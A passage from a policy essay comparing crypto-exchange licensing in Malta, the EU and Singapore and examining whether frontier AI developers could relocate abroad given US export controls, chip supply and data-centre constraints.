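Binance could benefit from Malta's name without forging anything. The government wanted a famous exchange to advertise its new laws, and Binance gained from appearing to have a home in the EU, so neither had much reason to correct the press. Banking law limits such confusion by reserving the word "bank" for licensed institutions. The phrase "Malta-based" can't be reserved in the same way, so it is important for a supervisor to state early and publicly that a newly announced arrival has no license. Had the MFSA issued its correction in 2018, the government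 would have lost little except some good publicity.

### Certifying technology, then AI

The 2018 laws also created the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, which certifies individual technologies, only at their developers' request, and doesn't license businesses. The scheme began with blockchain platforms and smart contracts (programs that carry out transactions automatically). In 2019 Malta extended it to AI as part of a national strategy to attract the industry.

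To get a certificate, the developer writes a "blueprint" describing what the system does and the limits it operates within. A systems auditor then tests whether the system matches the blueprint and has adequate controls, such as those for security. The authority approves the auditors, but the developer hires and pays one, as with VFA agents. The developer must also appoint a technical administrator who can intervene if something goes wrong, and keep a "forensic node", a store of records from which investigators can reconstruct what the system did. An AI system may also need a "harness", software that surrounds the model and checks its behavior against set limits.

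These requirements are sensible for a system with a narrow job, such as scoring loan applications. The auditor can compare what the system does with what the blueprint describes, and the records would help after an accident. They work less well for a frontier developer's general-purpose model, because nobody can list in advance everything it can do. If the blueprint leaves out a dangerous ability, the auditor has no reason to look for it, and the system can still pass the audit.

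The public could easily misread a certificate. It covers only one system, not the developer's other models or its finances, but a company could still advertise itself as "certified in Malta". Certification is also voluntary, so a developer that expects to fail can choose not to apply.

### One license for thirty countries

MiCA made a Maltese license much more valuable. Under passporting, a firm licensed in one member state can serve customers in all 30 countries of the European Economic Area.

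An exchange applies for a license in the country where it has its registered office. Once licensed, it tells its home supervisor which other countries it wants to enter, and the home supervisor notifies the supervisors there. The exchange must wait at most 15 days after filing this notice before it can serve customers in those countries. Their supervisors have no chance to examine it first.

The rules are fairly strict. A trading platform needs at least €150,000 of capital, must keep customers' coins apart from its own, and may not use them for itself. Zondacrypto's Estonian license came with no comparable check on customers' assets. The weak point is enforcement, because 30 countries rely on whichever supervisor the exchange picks to apply the rules properly.

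That supervisor's country has little to lose directly. If an exchange's customers were spread evenly across the population of the 30 countries, about one in 800 would live in Malta, and Maltese residents would bear about €125,000 of a €100 million loss of customers' money. Malta would have collected all the license fees and gained whatever jobs the exchange had created there. A scandal would also damage the country's reputation, and Estonia's crackdown showed that this can be a strong motive to act. But Estonia acted only after foreign customers had been losing money for years.

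Other countries can restrict a passported firm only if they have clear grounds to suspect a breach, inform its home supervisor and find that the problem continues. In September 2025 the head of France's markets authority said it might refuse to honor some passports, though she compared this to using an atomic weapon.

The MFSA has licensed Crypto.com and Gemini, which Bloomberg Law's *‘Blockchain Island’ Faces Off Against EU Over Crypto Regulation* (2026) listed among the firms Malta could lose to a central supervisor. OKX got a Maltese license in January 2025, a month before a Seychelles company in the same group pleaded guilty in the US.

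In June 2025 an unnamed senior regulator wondered how one of the EU's smallest countries could approve so many firms so fast, according to CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process*. Malta's regulator, the MFSA, can reasonably answer that it had supervised crypto firms under similar rules since 2018. MiCA allows a simplified procedure for companies that already hold a national license, so the quick approvals were not necessarily hasty. But under that procedure, a weakness in an old license could carry over into a passport for all of Europe.

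### What ESMA's reviewers found

ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, began reviewing Malta's crypto licensing in April 2025 and published an executive summary on July 10. According to Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations*, the review centered on a single crypto firm, which ESMA did not name. Staff from ESMA, the European Banking Authority and national authorities examined how Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, had approved the firm and supervised it in the first months after licensing.

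The MFSA received separate grades in three areas, according to BusinessNow.mt. It fully met expectations for its resources and how it had set up supervision, and largely met them for supervising the firm and using its powers. It only partially met them for the authorization process, because several "material issues" were still unresolved when it approved the firm.

According to CoinGeek, the reviewers thought the process "should have been more thorough" and that the MFSA should have allowed enough time to check compliance. They could not see why the MFSA had not made the firm fix its key deficiencies before authorising it (Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation*).

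This criticism is serious because a supervisor has the most bargaining power just before it grants a license. The applicant has every reason to fix problems quickly, and the supervisor can wait until it does. After approval, the supervisor must prove a breach before imposing a penalty, and the firm may already have customers in 30 countries who would suffer if it had to stop operating.

ESMA also told every national supervisor to look harder at five areas when licensing crypto firms. Regulation Tomorrow lists them:

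- whether staff and systems can keep up with the firm's growth
- conflicts of interest, including those that arise when one firm offers several services
- governance and dealings with other companies in the same group
- computer systems, including reliance on affiliates and outside suppliers
- "Web3" and decentralized products, including the promotion of unregulated services

FTX would have raised questions on at least the first three. On the last, the reviewers encouraged supervisors to go through an applicant's app or website as a customer would, to check that the right warnings appear, according to CryptoSlate's *European watchdog warns of ‘inadequate’ Malta crypto licensing for MiCA regulations*. This takes little effort and can catch the "halo effect" of a license on unregulated products.

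The review is limited evidence against Malta. It covered one firm, did not compare the MFSA with other supervisors, and did not find that any customer had lost money. ESMA was also an interested party, since it had proposed in 2024 to supervise large crypto firms itself. The panel included staff from national authorities, which reduces that worry but does not remove it.

### Malta's reading of the same report

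On the day ESMA published the summary, the MFSA (2025) welcomed it as confirmation that Malta was "largely meeting expectations" overall. It praised its own expertise and training and mentioned "opportunities to enhance processes", but not the lower grade for authorization. Its chief executive, Kenneth Farrugia, hoped the review would give "further confidence to those considering licensing in Malta". The local branch of the consulting firm PwC went further and titled its own summary *Malta sets the standard* (2025).

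"Largely" is a fair average of "fully", "largely" and "partially". But the MFSA received the lowest grade for how it examines exchanges before approving them, and a customer in Portugal relies on it to do that properly before letting an exchange into Portugal. Farrugia's remark was also aimed at applicants, and an unsound applicant would be very attracted to a well-staffed authority that approves firms before they have fixed their problems.

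The MFSA also pointed to its 2024 record of more than 200 inspections, 134 enforcement actions and €926,485 in penalties. These figures, from its annual report, appear to cover every industry it supervises. They show an active authority, but penalties totaling less than €1 million would do little to deter a global exchange.

### The complaint from Paris, Vienna and Rome

On September 15, 2025, the markets authorities of France (AMF), Austria (FMA) and Italy (Consob) asked the EU to have ESMA supervise the largest crypto firms. In *European Crypto-Asset Markets' Framework*, they note that ten platforms handle 90% of crypto trading and want to serve all of Europe from one member state. They accept that this is legitimate but argue that it encourages countries to compete through lighter rules and supervision. In MiCA's first months, they saw significant differences in how countries applied it,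 and they doubt that meetings and guidance can remove these differences.

MiCA already treats some crypto firms as "significant", but this mostly means that national supervisors report to ESMA on them after the fact. The three authorities want ESMA to license significant firms, supervise them and impose sanctions directly. They cite as precedents the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the eurozone's largest banks, and the EBA, which supervises the largest issuers of stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the euro).

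A second complaint is that some groups license a broker in the EU that sends customers' orders to an exchange outside Europe. The European supervisor can question the broker but cannot see the trades, and customers may lose MiCA's protections against market abuse and cyberattacks. The Bahamian commission had a similar problem when it registered one FTX company while another ran the main exchange. The three authorities propose that brokers send European customers' orders only to exchanges under MiCA or equivalent rules. They would also let a firm delegate essential functions to a foreign affiliate only if that affiliate is subject to equivalent rules or accepts European supervision.

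They also want an independent cybersecurity audit before any firm gets a license. A 2019 French law had let the country's authority require one, but the European Commission concluded that MiCA did not allow supervisors to demand cybersecurity certification at the licensing stage. Common rules can therefore stop a careful supervisor from making a check, as well as force a lax one to make it. Countries have good reason to examine what a shared standard leaves out before they give up their own.

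France, Austria and Italy have interests here too. Their own licensed firms compete with passported rivals, and ESMA is based in Paris. The three countries' account of the incentives is still convincing, because it relies mostly on how passporting works and very little on Malta's record.

### Objections to a central supervisor

Malta rejected the idea the next day (Reuters, *Malta's financial regulator opposes push to centralise EU crypto supervision*, 2025). In a fuller statement that week, the MFSA (2025) called it premature, because MiCA had applied to crypto firms for only nine months, and warned that more layers of supervision could harm competitiveness and innovation. It preferred to strengthen ESMA's existing work to make national supervision more consistent, including peer reviews.

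Christopher Buttigieg, a senior MFSA official, and the Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci make this case in a scholarly paper, *MiCA and the flawed premise of centralised supervision* (2026). They argue that the move to centralised supervision is a constitutional change, much more than a technical adjustment, and that it upsets the balance lawmakers originally struck.

Some larger countries share part of the worry. Belgium and the Netherlands wanted to avoid "unnecessary duplication" between ESMA and national authorities (Eunews, 2026). But the Dutch finance minister, Eelco Heinen, called for "a strong ESMA" that would directly supervise many of the biggest cross-border firms, Agence Europe reported.

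The argument about timing was reasonable in 2025 but gets weaker every year. Duplication is a risk if ESMA and a national authority both examine the same firm, but a full transfer of supervision would leave only one supervisor. Peer reviews are useful, but their main weakness is that they can come too late. In Malta's case, the reviewers found the unresolved problems after the firm already had its passport.

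The best argument for national supervision is that a central authority can also make mistakes, and its mistakes would affect every country at once. With several national supervisors, at least one may notice what the others missed, as happened when a Polish warning helped to stop Zondacrypto in Cyprus. This works only if supervisors share what they know and the home authority chooses to listen, since passporting gives the other countries no way to compel it.

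### The position in late 2026

The Commission proposed in December 2025 that ESMA should supervise every crypto firm with a MiCA license. But by May 2026 a broad majority of finance ministers wanted ESMA to supervise only the significant ones, according to the Council of the EU's *Presidency Steering Note on the Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026).

| Date | Who | Crypto firms that ESMA should supervise |
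|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | French, Austrian and Italian authorities | Significant firms, with others added case by case according to risk |
| September 2025 | Malta's supervisor | None for now |
| December 2025 | European Commission | All |
| October 2026 | EU finance ministers | Only the most significant cross-border firms at first |
| December 2026 | European Parliament's economic committee | Significant firms |

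The ministers settled the main points of their position on October 9, 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026) reported that a new ESMA board, with a chair and five independent members, would make decisions about the firms ESMA supervises. National authorities would keep control of ESMA's general policy and budget through a separate board. Luxembourg, another small country with a large financial industry, accepted the compromise (Tageblatt, *Kapitalmarktunion*, 2026).

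In November the ECB backed giving ESMA the power to license, supervise and sanction crypto firms (CryptoDesk, *La BCE veut placer les grandes plateformes crypto sous la supervision*, 2026). The parliamentary committee endorsed its version by 38 votes to 8 in December (The Brussels Times, *MEPs back tighter EU-wide market rules, eyeing securities supervision changes*, 2026). Parliament and the governments still have to negotiate a final text, so for now the MFSA supervises the exchanges it licensed.

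Much will depend on how the final law defines "significant". MiCA's current threshold for crypto firms is 15 million active users in the EU, which very few exchanges could reach. Zondacrypto, with most of its customers in Poland, would have fallen far short. Any threshold also leaves smaller firms free to choose their supervisor. An exchange could stay below the threshold by dividing its customers among several licensed companies, unless the law counts those companies' customers together.

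## Singapore: strict licensing and the firms outside it

Singapore also wanted to become a crypto hub, but its licenses were much harder to get. Estonia still had 369 license holders in May 2022. In August, only six crypto firms held a license from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor. Several companies that the press called "Singapore-based" failed that year, but none of them held a crypto license.

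### Who got a license

The Payment Services Act took effect on January 28, 2020. A crypto firm that was already in business could carry on without a license if it applied within six months. This exemption lasted until MAS approved or rejected the application, or the firm withdrew it.

Eighteen months later, MAS had not licensed any crypto firms. About 170 had applied, 30 had withdrawn after discussions with MAS, and MAS had rejected two, according to MAS's *Reply To New Zealand Parliamentary Question On Digital Payment Token Service Provider* (2021). (A republisher added "New Zealand" to the title by mistake. The question came from a Singaporean member of parliament.) About 90 firms were operating under the exemption.

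The later figures come from MAS's *Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question On Licences Awarded To DPT Service Providers* (2022), FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026), an opinion article in Forkast, and Fintech News Singapore, which reported the most recent count.

| Date | Crypto applications since 2020 | Crypto firms licensed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | About 170 | 0 | MAS |
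| Mid-2022 | Almost 200 | 6 | Forkast (applications); MAS (licenses) |
| End of 2024 | Not given | 29 | FATF |
| Most recent count | Nearly 300 | 37 | Fintech News Singapore |

Forkast counted 14 approvals in mid-2022, but this probably included firms with only preliminary approval. Other payment firms got licenses more easily. Fintech News Singapore reported that by April 2022, MAS had approved 87 of more than 580 applications for payment licenses of all kinds.

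Between 2020 and 2024, 80% of crypto applications ended in withdrawal or rejection. That rate doesn't prove that MAS turned away the right firms, just as TRUSTe's rejection rate didn't prove that its seal filtered well. FATF describes a case that provides better evidence. In October 2022, MAS read nine suspicious-transaction reports that an applicant had filed about its own customers. Most of these customers were newly formed foreign companies with no clear link to Singapore, and the applicant had been slow to notice their large transfers. The applicant refused to review its procedures and withdrew its application in September 2023. MAS then checked every month that the firm was winding down properly, including by returning customers' assets.

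MAS examined how this applicant had behaved, whereas Estonia's officials had mostly checked paperwork. MAS had the staff to do this, with more than 40 people in its anti-money-laundering department and over 400 in departments that supervise the whole financial industry.

But the license covered little more than Estonia's. It focused on money laundering and terrorist financing, plus technology risks such as weak cybersecurity. In *Remarks by Mr Ravi Menon, Managing Director, MAS*, Menon (2022) acknowledged that most countries' crypto rules did not yet cover consumer protection or the reserves behind stablecoins. In 2022, a Singaporean license was reasonable evidence that a firm had competent compliance staff, but much weaker evidence that it held the coins it owed customers.

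### Three failures in 2022

Terraform Labs created TerraUSD, a token that was supposed to be worth one dollar but had no dollars behind it. Anyone could swap one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna, a second token. This worked as long as people wanted Luna. In May 2022 holders rushed to swap, the new Luna flooded the market, and its price, which had peaked at more than $100, fell to almost nothing.

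Menon said Terraform Labs had no license from MAS, had never applied for one, and had not asked for an exemption. MAS therefore did not supervise it.

In 2013 MAS registered Three Arrows Capital, a crypto hedge fund, as a fund manager under a lighter regime for small firms with professional clients. It could serve at most 30 qualified investors and manage at most S$250 million (about $180 million). A size limit like this is a reasonable substitute for close supervision only if the supervisor finds out when a firm exceeds it. Three Arrows was over the limit from July to September 2020 and again from November 2020 to August 2021, according to Bloomberg's *Singapore Regulator Reprimands Three Arrows Over Disclosures*.

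The firm then moved its only fund to a company in the British Virgin Islands. It told MAS that this company was unrelated, although the two had a shareholder in common. MAS published its reprimand, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Reprimands Three Arrows Capital For Providing False Information*, on June 30, 2022, ten months after the second breach ended. By then, the fund's solvency was already in doubt.

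Hodlnaut borrowed crypto from its customers and lent it out. In March 2022 MAS gave it in-principle approval, a preliminary decision to grant a license once the firm met the remaining requirements. On August 8 Hodlnaut suspended customer withdrawals and said it would drop its license application (Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore-based crypto lender Hodlnaut suspends withdrawals*, 2022). MAS had rescinded the approval by the next day (Bloomberg's *Singapore Regulator Reiterates Crypto Dangers Amid Hodlnaut Woes*, 2022).

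Even a full license might not have helped Hodlnaut's lenders. In a statement quoted by Vulcan Post, the company described its regulated service as its "token swap feature" and mentioned borrowing and lending separately. The approval therefore does not seem to have covered the part of the business that held customers' savings.

### What MAS said, and what the public could see

On July 19, 2022, Menon said that the failed firms the press called "Singapore-based" (Terraform Labs, Three Arrows and the lender Vauld) had "little to do with" the country's crypto rules. MAS was still reviewing Vauld's license application. Menon added that Three Arrows had stopped managing funds in Singapore before the problems that made it insolvent.

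His defense works well for Terraform Labs but less well for Three Arrows, which had been registered with MAS for almost nine years and had broken its limits while still managing money in Singapore. Hodlnaut, which MAS had examined and been ready to license, failed three weeks after his remarks. MAS had approved Hodlnaut two months before Luna collapsed, so the lender may have been solvent at the time, but MAS's checks were not designed to find out whether a lender could repay its customers.

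A careful customer could have learned some of this from MAS, which listed the exempt firms on its website and had warned since 2017 that people could lose everything they put into crypto. In January 2022 MAS also restricted advertising of crypto services in public places, which led to the removal of Bitcoin ATMs and train station posters.

A foreign customer would have learned very little from Terraform Labs' absence from MAS's lists, because a Singaporean company with customers only abroad didn't need a crypto license. Three Arrows' registration was genuine, but outsiders couldn't see that the fund had grown larger than it allowed until MAS published the reprimand.

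With Hodlnaut, the problem was the term "in-principle approval", which many customers would have read as a green light. When MAS issued its first preliminary approvals in August 2021, it stated clearly that these firms "do not yet hold payment services licences". Yet the consulting firm East & Partners relayed this statement in an article titled *Digital Payment Token (DPT) Providers Get Greenlight From MAS* (East & Partners, 2021). MAS could have avoided this confusion by telling applicants privately and letting them announce only a full license.

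### The cost of a long queue

The exemption for firms awaiting a decision caused another failure. Amazingtech, which ran an exchange called Tokenize Xchange, was in business before the Payment Services Act and kept operating while MAS considered its application. MAS eventually rejected the application and told the company to wind down. In August 2025, more than five years after the Act took effect, a Singapore court put the company under outside management because it could not pay its customers. It owed them about S$266 million (just over $200 million), according to MAS's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Question On The Ceasing Of Operations* (2025).

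A member of parliament asked how many Singaporean customers had lost money. MAS replied that it did not know because it did not regulate the company. It also pointed out that its website and the company's customer agreement had disclosed that the exchange had no license.

The rejection suggests that MAS's entry check worked in the end. But for years before it, Amazingtech could take customers' money without meeting the standards for a licensed exchange. Slow, careful decisions protect the public only if applicants cannot grow while they wait. MAS could have capped the assets that exempt firms held or set an end date for every exemption.

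### Firms with customers only abroad

The Payment Services Act did not cover companies that operated from Singapore but had no customers there. Alvin Tan, a member of MAS's board, told parliament in April 2022 that nobody supervised such firms for money laundering and that this created "reputational risks for the Republic" (CoinGape's *Singapore’s MAS Will Regulate Virtual Asset Services Providers*). The Bahamas' 2020 Act had a similar gap.

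Parliament passed a law that month to close Singapore's gap, a few weeks before Luna collapsed. The licensing requirement took effect only on June 30, 2025. Since then, according to MAS's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Clarifies Regulatory Regime For Digital Token Service Providers* (2025), a firm in Singapore that serves only foreign customers has needed a license if it deals in payment tokens such as Bitcoin or in tokens that represent investments. Firms already licensed to serve Singaporeans can serve foreigners too.

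MAS announced that it would "generally" not grant the new license. According to Singapore Law Watch's *MAS clarifies position on regulation of digital token service providers*, MAS considered the risk of money laundering higher in these businesses and was "unable to effectively supervise" a firm whose real activity took place abroad. Estonia's finance ministry had reached much the same conclusion about its own crypto firms, but only after the country had licensed more than a thousand.

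FATF describes the policy more bluntly, as a goal of "approving zero applications". Its assessors arrived the day after the rule took effect, and their visit may have influenced the rule's timing. Nobody had applied by the time they left in mid-July. MAS was still just as restrictive a year later, according to the accounting network RSM (2026).

In practice the rule is close to a ban. It protects Singapore's reputation by stopping firms from using a Singaporean address to reassure customers whom no Singaporean official is protecting. It protects those customers much less, because a firm that leaves can keep serving them from another country, as many Estonian license holders did from Lithuania.

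Firms without a license had to stop this business by June 30, 2025. Goh (2025), in *Digital token service providers relocating should not be surprised at new licensing*, reported that companies were scrambling to move operations and staff abroad, and that MAS thought they should have expected the change. It is unclear how many left. These firms had not needed a license before, so they don't appear in the licensing figures.

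### Did strictness drive the industry away?

In 2022 many people in the industry thought strict licensing was hurting Singapore. A Forkast article listed the losses: Binance had withdrawn its exchange from Singapore after failing to get a license, Huobi had stopped serving the country, and Bybit had moved to Dubai. The author argued that neither officials nor entrepreneurs can know in advance which crypto projects will survive, so a government should let firms in and prosecute fraud afterwards.

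A licensing authority only has to judge whether a firm can look after its customers. That is much easier than predicting whether its product will succeed, which officials can't do. Prosecution after the fact works only if the penalties are severe, and FATF found that Singapore's penalties for unlicensed payment services were too low to deter anyone. One person received 18 months in prison for transferring more than S$640 million without a license.

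Three Arrows is also on Forkast's list of firms that were shifting staff to Dubai, though the author concedes that it was by then "going up in flames". A country loses little when a firm like that leaves, so counting departures overstates the harm from strict rules.

In *Yes to digital asset innovation, no to cryptocurrency speculation*, Menon (2022) quoted an applicant who called MAS's licensing process "a slow and tedious ordeal" and observers who thought Singapore was losing its appeal as a hub. He replied on MAS's behalf that careful checks take time and that it wanted a particular kind of hub. MAS was courting banks and technology companies that used blockchains for payments and trade finance, and trying to discourage the public from speculating, so some of the exchanges that left were firms it had never much wanted.

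The crypto industry stayed in Singapore, despite the prediction that it would leave. The number of licensed crypto firms rose from six in August 2022 to 29 at the end of 2024, and MAS has since granted more licenses. The 29 firms handled transactions worth S$157 billion (about $115 billion). If that is a yearly figure, it is more than three times what Estonia's 42 remaining firms handled in 2024. FATF's *Singapore's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* calls the country one of the world's most significant hubs for crypto services.

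These figures can't show how large the industry would have become under looser rules. Crypto prices recovered strongly between 2022 and 2024, so business would probably have grown under almost any regime. The figures also don't cover the jobs or tax revenue that the licensed firms brought. Menon reported record fintech investment of $3.9 billion in 2021, but that figure is even less useful because it covers all financial technology and predates most of the complaints.

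A smaller or poorer country might also lose more firms by being this strict. Singapore was already a major financial center, whose fund managers handled S$6 trillion, 77% of it from abroad. A Forkast writer thought Binance had kept many of its operations there because of the low corporate taxes. A firm may put up with a slow and demanding supervisor to get those advantages, but a country whose main attraction is an easy license has much less to offer once the license is hard to get.

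## How much of an AI developer can move abroad

Crypto firms can change countries quickly. FTX had a Bahamian license within three months of setting up a company there. An exchange is mostly software, staff and customer accounts, which are all easy to move across borders. A frontier AI developer also needs huge numbers of chips, as much electricity as a city, a lot of capital and, if it is American, permission from the US government. If such a company can't leave, a small country has little hope of attracting it with light rules, and the lessons from crypto apply mainly to other kinds of AI business.

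### Could Washington block a departure?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, written by Anders Woodruff and published by Redwood Research in February 2026, considers a company that leaves to escape US control. The company would have to take its chips, staff, money and models with it, because American law could still reach it if it rented American data centers.

The president controls chip exports through the Export Administration Regulations, which apply even when a company ships its own chips abroad without selling them. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Woodruff thinks this would cover corporate funds and model weights, the numbers learned in training that someone needs to run a copy of the model.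 Neither power requires a vote in Congress, and violators can go to prison.

A secret move would be close to impossible. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier developer would have to move millions. If it left its chips behind and sent only its people, it would need new chips, and the US could threaten to withhold American equipment and software from any manufacturer that supplied them. The company would also lose its American investors and every international bank that wants to do business in the US, so it would struggle even to pay salaries.

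The argument about chips is very strong. The one about emergency powers is less certain, because a company's own decision to leave is not obviously a threat from abroad, and Woodruff relies on presidents having read that phrase broadly. He says little about gradual departures, except to predict a backlash. If a developer put each new data center abroad, there would be no single exit for the White House to block. But the government could stop this too. The Biden administration issued a rule, since rescinded, that would have made companies keep at least half of their computing power in the US.

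### A million chips against 57,000

The idea of poaching a frontier developer became popular in Europe after the US defense secretary announced in late February that he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and bar it from work with defense contractors. In March 2026, Leicht argued in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that Europeans could not simply invite the company over. Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online in a single 2.2-gigawatt project, while the EU's whole public network of AI supercomputers had roughly 57,000 accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models.

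That ratio of about 17 to 1 is rough, because the chips differ in power and the European figure leaves out private data centers. A later comparison avoids both problems. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. In 2025 the US hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing power, and the EU less than 5%.

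Europe will not catch up soon. Its planned "AI gigafactories" drew 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but a year later the European Commission had not issued its formal call for proposals and nobody had started building. By December 2025, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also modeled what a 100-megawatt data center would be worth in ten countries. In the US it would be worth about $10 billion over twelve years. Opening a year late would reduce that by about $550 million, and losing the usual state tax incentives would reduce it by $338 million. They estimate that getting from project approval to running chips takes 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the US, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. A British project approved in December 2026 would open around October 2029.

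The model leaves out AI law, so it can't show whether a special statute or exemption would attract a developer. But it suggests that a host with spare electricity and quick permits has more to offer than one with only a new law.

Access to capital and data centers also ties developers to the US. Leicht argued that Anthropic wanted to be the first large AI company to sell shares to the public, and that it would have to restart that process on a smaller stock exchange if it moved. He doubted that it could keep using American data centers from abroad, since the US government could restrict a foreign company's remote access to them.

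### Which parts can move

Most of this discussion concerns companies that move abroad entirely. A developer can also move only part of its operations, and the host country's rules then apply to that part.

| What moves | How easily | Rules it would meet in the host country | What the host could not reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding company | Easily on paper, unless Washington objects | Company and tax law | Labs and data centers elsewhere |
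| Stock listing | At a high cost in capital | Disclosure to investors | Decisions about training and release |
| Research office | Gradually, if staff will go | Employment law and any rules on AI research | Models the company trains elsewhere |
| Data center | Two to three and a half years for a new one | Planning, energy and security rules | Developers abroad who rent its machines |
| Subsidiary that sells the model | Easily | Consumer, privacy and AI product law | The parent company that built the model |
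| Smaller developer | As a whole company, if it can rent chips | All of the above | Very little |
| Open-weight release | At once | Any rules on publishing a model | Copies that people have already downloaded |

The parts of a developer that are easiest to move give the host country the least insight into the model. If a developer moved its holding company to Malta, officials there could read its accounts and identify its owners, but they would have no more power over a lab in San Francisco than the Bahamian commission had over Alameda. The company could still call itself Malta-based, as the press described Binance. Inference Magazine notes that treaties are closing some old loopholes, so moving a holding company also saves less tax than it used to.

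A country that hosted an AI developer's sales subsidiary would be in the position The Bahamas was in with FTX Digital Markets. It could ask how the subsidiary handles complaints and customers' data, but the parent company would decide which models to train and when to release them. The country could regulate those models without hosting the subsidiary, because its law can cover foreign developers' products, as the EU's AI Act does.

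Inspectors can walk into a data center, and the host country can cut off its power. But the operator may only rent out machines and not know what its customers run on them, in which case a permit for the building would be no evidence about the models inside it.

Research offices are hard to move because people have homes and families. Inference Magazine expects this to matter less as AI agents do more of the work, since software can switch between data centers. If that happens, countries will compete harder on electricity and chips, and a developer will be less tied to the country where its staff live.

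Smaller AI developers are the most like crypto exchanges. They can rent their chips and move their founders in a few months, and the host's supervisor could then examine the whole company. Adverse selection is also a bigger danger with small developers than with frontier developers, because a small company that expects to fail a strict country's checks can leave.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download and run. Revoking the developer's license afterward would not affect copies already downloaded, so a supervisor has to make any checks before publication.

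### The order that switched off two models

The US government soon restricted models as well as chips. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, call the license requirement the first US export control on an AI model.

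According to Reuters reporting cited by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, the letter warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Anthropic said the dispute was about "jailbreaks", methods of getting around a model's safety controls, and that the ones in question were minor and common to other models.

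The Commerce Department has long sent private letters like this one to chip exporters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found no precedent for one this broad and noted that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". According to DW, he withdrew the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to measures that included looking for security risks and dealing with them itself.

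For 18 days, the US acted as the licensing authority for two AI models in every country. A host country with an Anthropic sales office or data center would have lost access to them, whatever license it had granted. A research office abroad would also have lost access to its own company's best models.

The clearance was also narrow. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes an announcement in which Lutnick cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong hands. A host country that took this evaluation as proof that the models were safe for its residents would make the same mistake as a customer who trusts a crypto license.

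Competitors took advantage of the episode. The day after the order, the Chinese lab Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that any company could run it on its own hardware. Japan's leading AI lab, Sakana, promoted its model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these launches as responses to the order. Only the marketing can have been a response, since the models would have taken too long to train, but it shows that developers see demand for AI that Washington can't switch off. Singapore's national model and the UAE's K2-Think both build on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

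### Chips in other countries' data centers

American officials also decide which foreign data centers get advanced chips. On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put into effect a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from getting around chip controls by using data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026). Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often rent one in, say, Malaysia. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

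Under the new rule, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data center needs a license if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores just under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Sites that share work over a network count as one, and an operator that takes on such customers later also needs a license. Data centers that already serve them have 90 days to get one.

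The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, but exempts companies with an American parent. Lutnick judged that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Singapore is on the list despite its reputation for strict financial supervision. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that Singapore's government was already reviewing the rule two days before the rule took effect.

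Even if an American developer moved its parent company to Singapore only on paper, it would therefore lose the exclusion and need a US license for new chips at its sites in all five countries. Moving the parent to China would be worse. BIS guidance from May 2026 had already stated that the license requirement for chips depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters (BIS, 2026).

Crypto supervisors could learn from the American rule, which, unlike the Bahamian law that missed Alameda, follows ownership up to the top of the group and requires data centers to check who owns their customers. But the rule serves US security and doesn't require anyone to check whether a developer tests its models or could contain an accident, so a host country that wants to know has to find out for itself.

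### Threats to leave

Companies sometimes try to prevent regulation by threatening to leave the country. The threat works only if officials believe the company could leave and would be better off elsewhere. Woodruff concludes that frontier developers can't use this threat against the US government, which could stop them from leaving.

Leicht argues that a public invitation from Europe wouldn't help Anthropic. The US government knows the company can't leave, so the invitation would give Anthropic no bargaining power. It would also help the administration portray Anthropic as disloyal, and force the company to decline before anyone could discuss a smaller expansion.

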